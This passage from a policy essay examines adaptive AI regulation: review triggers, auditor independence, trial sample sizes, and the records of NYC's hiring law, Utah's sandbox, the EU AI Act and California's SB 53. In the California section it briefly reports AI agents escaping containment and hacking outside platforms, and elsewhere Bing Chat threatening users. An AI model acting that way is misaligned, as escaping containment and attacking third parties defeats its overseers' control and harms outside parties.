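Other writers have concentrated on adaptive regulation, in which lawmakers design a rule from the start so that they can revise it as evidence arrives. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) assessed eight European Union digital laws against 14 criteria, including whether regulators must collect data, what prompts a revision and who can start one. Most required data collection and periodic reviews, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, could start a revision. Schrepel (2025) also found, in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, that six of the eight laws used phrases such as "where appropriate" that made reviews optional in practice.

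Schrepel's main remedy is to set numerical triggers for reviewing a law, which would supply the threshold that Greenstone's 2011 plan lacked. For example, a review would have to begin if harmful incidents reached a set frequency or compliance costs exceeded the forecast. Regulators would also review technical annexes about once a year and core provisions about every five years, and each time they would have to propose a change or explain why none was needed. A group of member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population could also demand a review.

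Schrepel also wants regulators to receive data continuously and in a form computers can process. This would reveal problems sooner, but it would not show what the rule had caused. If incidents fall after a rule takes effect, it may be because developers released better models. Schrepel recognizes a version of this problem, which is that there is no data on companies that a rule stopped people from founding. He suggests comparing countries, surveying entrepreneurs and using sandboxes, which he describes as controlled experiments, although a sandbox made up of volunteers is not one.

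He does not cite Greenstone. He cites a 2019 draft on adaptive regulation by the American scholars Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, but as a source on the need for real-time data, so the citation is not evidence that Greenstone influenced him.

Wiener's earlier work also appears in the introduction to *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. The introduction does not mention Greenstone. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, with both retrospective and periodic reviews. For extreme risks, it advises regulators to define the outcome they fear and plan for different scenarios in advance. It also warns that developers may evade a rule or provoke a backlash against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with some harms as well as prevent them.

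An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposed "contingent laws" that legislators would pass now but that would take effect automatically, depending on what AI does. These laws resemble Greenstone's expansion provision, but AI's effects would trigger them even if nobody had tested them. They partly address the problem of omission in Greenstone's plan, because they can apply to a danger that no existing rule covers.

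### Who chooses the auditor

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on audits, which are of little use if auditors have a financial reason not to report bad news. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looks for lessons in fields such as finance, food and medicine. It cites the Gujarat trial as evidence that auditors report more accurately when a common fund pays them than when the audited firm does. It also cites evidence that car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before.

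Raji and colleagues found similar conflicts of interest in AI. HireVue, which sells hiring software, controlled the scope of its own audit and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the results. They concluded that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditors, or a central fund should pay them, and that an oversight board should set standards and discipline auditors who break them.

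The Gujarat trial tested its reforms as a package, so an AI audit system that copied only the central fund might not get the same result. The AI equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks would be a second team that repeats a random sample of the auditor's tests without warning.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about payment in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They listed insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers and an industry-wide levy as alternatives to payment by the audited company. But they said evidence on these alternatives was limited, with a few exceptions they did not describe, and recommended further research rather than any one of them. That research could be a trial like Gujarat's.

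### How many firms a trial needs

Whether a trial can settle a question depends on how many firms it covers and how common the harm is. As an illustration, suppose a regulator applies a rule to one group of firms, leaves an equal group without it, and compares the share of firms in each group that have a failure within a year. The standard formula for the number of firms needed in each group is:

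n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the rule and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect when the rule has none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

If the rule cuts the rate of a common failure from 40 percent to 20 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.40 and the squared difference is 0.04, so each group needs about 80 firms. If it cuts the rate of a rare harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the squared difference is 0.000025 and each group needs about 4,700 firms. The rule halves the rate in both cases, but the second trial needs nearly 60 times as many firms.

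Trials are therefore realistic for rules on AI products that thousands of businesses use, such as hiring software, but much less realistic for rules aimed at a few frontier developers. If there were six such developers, with three in each group, and three of the six had a serious failure, all three failures would fall in the same group one time in ten by chance. Even the most lopsided result would therefore miss the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance.

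A regulator could count individual deployments of a model instead of companies, but deployments of the same model tend to fail together. If each group has five companies and the correlation between deployments from the same company is 0.05, the group can never provide more information than 100 independent deployments (5 ÷ 0.05), however many it contains. That might be enough for the common failure but is far too little for the rare one. Varying the rule within each company would help, for example by inspecting a random selection of its products, but this won't work for a rule about how a company trains its one leading model.

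A trial could instead measure something more common than the harm itself. About 40 independent audits in each group would be enough to detect a fall in false audit readings as large as Gujarat's, from 29 percent to about 6 percent. A regulator would then have to assume that accurate audits help prevent catastrophes. That is plausible, but the trial could not show it.

### Evidence that only rules can produce

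Because trials can reveal little about catastrophes, a government that insists on proof before it regulates may never act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that insisting on proof can also prevent anyone from collecting the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

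They also warned against relying on a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a 28 percent chance of failure, nine successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20, so the record was very weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now. Their 15 suggestions include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, commissioning independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.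 Such rules would generate much of the data that Greenstone wanted every regulation to provide.

Casper and colleagues called the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, but they gave no estimate of its cost. Dickinson and Frazier were more concerned about paperwork, pointing to federal environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each although the government knows little about whether they are worth it. Process rules therefore need testing too, and they are easier to test because an evaluator can check whether the regulator learns of incidents from reports that it would otherwise have missed, without waiting for a catastrophe.

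The shortage of evidence also makes automatic expiry dangerous. Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because they put the burden of proof on those who want to keep a rule. But even if a rule halved the rare harm in the illustration, a government trial with 80 firms in each group would miss the effect more than nine times in ten. A legislature that followed the evidence would see the cost of compliance from the start but no clear benefit, and would let a good rule lapse.

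Schrepel's mandatory reviews are safer for rules of this kind because the rule stays in force while regulators decide whether to tighten or relax it. Expiry makes more sense for technical details. For example, some AI bills apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Dickinson and Frazier note that such thresholds will soon cover many more models than legislators intended. A law could let the threshold expire while keeping the duty in force.

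### Changing models and spreading rules

AI models may change before a trial ends. The Gujarat trial lasted two years, and Brennen and Perault chose the same period for three of their four bills. Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and wanted findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer held. A rule's basic categories can also go out of date. Schrepel points out that the EU's 2021 draft AI law sorted systems by intended purpose, which made little sense for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Schrepel adds that lawmakers could redesign the draft only because they had not yet adopted it.

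Shorter trials would not help much. Cutting the trial of the rare harm from a year to six months would halve the number of failures to observe, so each group would need about 9,400 firms instead of about 4,700. It would be better to test rules that will still matter after today's models have been replaced, such as those on who chooses the auditor or how quickly a company must report an incident.

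A rule can also spread beyond the place that adopts it. Dickinson and Frazier cited California's flammability standard for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and brought potentially toxic flame retardants into homes across the country. An AI developer may likewise prefer to sell one version of a model everywhere. If a California AI rule also changes the product sold in Texas, a comparison of the two states could find no difference even if the rule worked. The same problem weakens Schrepel's suggestion to compare countries.

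Dickinson and Frazier want states to respect constitutional limits on regulating beyond their borders. For a trial, it may be more practical to vary something local, such as how often a state inspects the hospitals or employers that use AI there.

### Leaving AI to the courts

Passing fewer laws, as Dickinson (2026) proposed in *Law Proofing the Future*, would avoid most of these difficulties. Dickinson argued that general law on injury, fraud and contracts already covers most of what AI can do, and that judges can adapt it case by case. Legislators know too little about a changing technology to write detailed rules for it, and large companies are well placed to shape the rules that legislators do write. Agencies then struggle to update those rules because the procedure for changing a regulation is slow and legally risky.

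His article with Frazier uses defamation as an example. Liability has never depended on whether a person wrote the false statement, so courts can apply existing law to a chatbot's output. They add that lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislature could have predicted. Schrepel agrees in part, observing that rules which prevent harm in advance lead to fewer court decisions and so leave less evidence of what works.

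That record is a poor substitute for an experiment, though. A case reaches court only if someone notices the harm, can trace it to a defendant and can afford to sue, so the cases judges see are not a fair sample of AI's effects. Courts also mostly act after the injury, which is little help if the injury is catastrophic and the company responsible cannot pay for it. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts can be slow and inconsistent, and would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new systemic risks.

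Governments can also test the liability rules that courts apply. Brennen and Perault's generative AI bill would try out a looser standard of liability. Adding a randomly chosen comparison group could help show whether that standard increases defamation or only the number of chatbots.

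## Review and expiry in AI laws, 2021 to 2026

Four AI laws adopted since 2021 include some way to learn from experience. New York City makes employers publish audits of hiring software, and Utah gave its AI law an expiry date. The European Union scheduled reviews of its AI Act, while California has officials collect incident reports and reconsider the law's definitions every year. Greenstone proposed beginning with small trials, but all four governments applied their rules to everyone covered from the start. The table shows where the laws stood in December 2026.

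| Law | Comparison group | Data | Reviewer | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (2021) | None | Employers post their own audits; the city keeps no public archive | None required; the state comptroller audited enforcement | Stays in force |
| Utah, AI Policy Act (2024) | None | State AI office reports yearly to a legislative committee | The office that runs the sandbox | Expires July 1, 2027, unless legislators extend it |
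| EU AI Act (2024) | None | Companies report serious incidents to authorities; reviews go to Parliament and Council | European Commission, which also enforces part of the Act | Stays in force |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | None | Confidential incident reports; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Department of Technology, for definitions only | Stays in force |

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard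 a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, chosen at random by researchers from a list made up largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

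These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers hiring software only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, is exempt from it, or does not use such software. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance."

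The audits that employers posted looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result, which could help someone sue. Employers also choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit reports many ratios and is counted in the 53 percent if just one is below 0.8. The quality of the audits was a bigger concern. Some used randomly generated applicant scores, so they didn't measure how the software treats real people.

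Most audits (83 percent) also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose s of a group's n known applicants advanced, and x other applicants did not state their group. The group's true selection rate could be as low as s ÷ (n + x) or as high as (s + x) ÷ (n + x). In the example above, if 20 more applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who failed to advance, the women's rate would fall to 40 ÷ 120 and their impact ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28 percent if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

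In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints, but because the hotline worked so badly, this is poor evidence that employers were complying. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

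The two academic studies examined what employers posted, and the comptroller examined enforcement. None of them measured whether the law had reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues concluded that its design made this impossible to know. To measure this, a researcher would need hiring results from before July 2023 and from similar employers outside the city, and the law requires neither. Counting posted audits can also miss some of the law's effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using its software for New York jobs. That change may have helped or harmed applicants, but it would not appear in a count of audits.

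### Utah's expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire a year later. It requires nurses, accountants and other licensed professionals to tell clients when they are dealing with generative AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained in *Chatbots in Check*. The Act, which the legislature passed as *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), also created a state AI office and a sandbox called the learning laboratory.

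Legislators extended the Act about five weeks before it was due to expire. AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the extension bill to February 24, 2025, and its enactment to March 25. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moves the expiry date to July 1, 2027, and gives no reasons. The Act did not make renewal depend on evidence, though supporters may have offered some in hearings. The Act had been in force for less than ten months when the bill appeared, which is too short for a serious study of its effects. The Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), part of the state code, still gave the 2027 date in August 2026.

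The learning laboratory comes closer to Greenstone's idea than most sandboxes do, because one of its official purposes is to evaluate how well current and proposed AI rules work. The AI office can relax a rule for a company for up to 12 months. The office must report each year to a legislative committee on its findings and the laws it recommends.

However, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) deleted the requirement that the office set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. That requirement would have made those findings more useful. The office must still audit participants and report results, but it no longer has to define success in advance. The same bill allows two one-year extensions instead of one, so an agreement can now last three years. An agreement signed in late 2026 would be less than a year old when the Act expires,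 which gives participants a reason to lobby for the Act to be renewed again, whatever the results.

The sandbox's best-known participant is Doctronic. Utah normally requires a doctor to renew prescriptions, but its agreement with Doctronic lets the company's AI review requests and renew prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs for a year. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) praised the arrangement because an agency can act faster than a legislature and is harder for established interests to lobby case by case. It also warned that waivers for individual companies invite favoritism and involve too much paperwork to work at scale, and suggested moving towards waivers for any company that meets a performance benchmark.

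Those lessons concern how to run a sandbox. The Foundation's article doesn't establish whether relaxing the rule was safe, because it gives no figures on wrong renewals, side effects or patients who ran out of medicine. The case is unusually well suited to a randomized trial. The relaxed rule normally requires a doctor's approval, so randomly assigning renewal requests to the AI or to doctors would test both the product and the rule.

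### The EU's scheduled reviews

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether larger changes are needed, such as adding new areas to the high-risk list. It must also evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, and propose amendments "where appropriate."

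Article 112 requires the Commission to pay particular attention in the 2028 report to national authorities' resources, the fines they impose, the available technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. This information would show whether the regulatory system is operating, but not whether it prevents harm. When the Commission proposes amendments, it must take account of AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article does not require it to estimate what would have happened without the law.

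Between reviews, the Commission can amend parts of the Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, objects. It can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area the Act already names and is at least as risky as those on the list. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if this does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also adjust the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Changing the list of banned practices requires ordinary legislation. The Commission can therefore extend the rules without a new law, as Greenstone's expansion provision would allow, but its powers depend on its view of the risk, not on proof that the rules work.

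The Commission is not an independent reviewer. Its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and also gathers evidence for revising them. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the office has no legal independence from the Commission. Greenstone's plan gave the job of reviewing rules to an outside board.

The Act should at least produce plenty of data. Companies must monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, and every member state must set up a sandbox that contributes to "evidence-based regulatory learning." *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) cautions that sandboxes don't automatically produce this learning. It cites a review of a decade of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that benefits to participating firms had improved regulation more widely. It recommends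 that regulators set objectives in advance, keep negative results and report findings in comparable forms.

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. As Raposo (2026) explains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, and the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the Omnibus delayed them without fixing them.

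The main argument for delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by the new dates at the latest. That would have been a sunrise clause, but the final version kept only the fixed dates. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues confirm that important standards were still missing. Their absence was good evidence that companies would struggle to comply on time, but it could not show whether the duties were worth their cost.

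The high-risk duties had not yet applied by then, so no review could have measured their effects. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) had written in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that it remained to be seen whether meeting the requirements would achieve the Act's goals, and the delay postponed the answer. The bans had applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, but Article 112 did not require a full evaluation of either before 2029.

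If that evaluation keeps its original date, the Commission will have 20 months of experience with the stand-alone systems instead of 36, and 12 months with the built-in ones instead of 24. But the delay gives authorities time to record errors and complaints before the duties begin. For the first eight months, the duties will cover only the stand-alone systems. Researchers could compare how much the record of errors and complaints changes in each group, though hiring software and medical devices are too different to compare their harms directly.

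### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models," defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, much as Casper and colleagues recommended.

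The law requires the California Department of Technology to assess, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology. The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. The state's tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report as of August.

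The department can only make recommendations, so an outdated threshold stays in place until legislators vote to change it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions directly and would have required independent audits, but legislators dropped both provisions. The annual review also covers only whom the law applies to, not whether its safety duties work.

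Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The office takes the reports through a confidential portal, and the bill exempts them from public records requests (text published by the law firm Sidley). From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson 2025, for the news site CalMatters). Greenstone would have published the underlying data as well. Readers cannot tell from totals alone whether developers with stricter safety practices have fewer incidents.

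The first year exposed a gap in what developers have to report. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This excludes most near misses, which are more common than catastrophes and would give the state far more data on what prevents catastrophes.

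Governor Gavin Newsom responded on September 18, 2026, with an executive order that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as LAist reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order also sped up work on two new laws about AI audits. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, one law creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and the other creates a register of auditors starting in 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited.

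In November the state published recommendations that go much further, including wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) linked the recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations were not yet law in December 2026.

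California thus began rethinking SB 53 before the law's first definitions report or incident summary was due. That was a reasonable response to events, but officials were proposing stronger rules without having measured the effects of the existing ones. Other states had moved even sooner. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under Greenstone's plan, a rule would spread only after a trial had shown that it worked.
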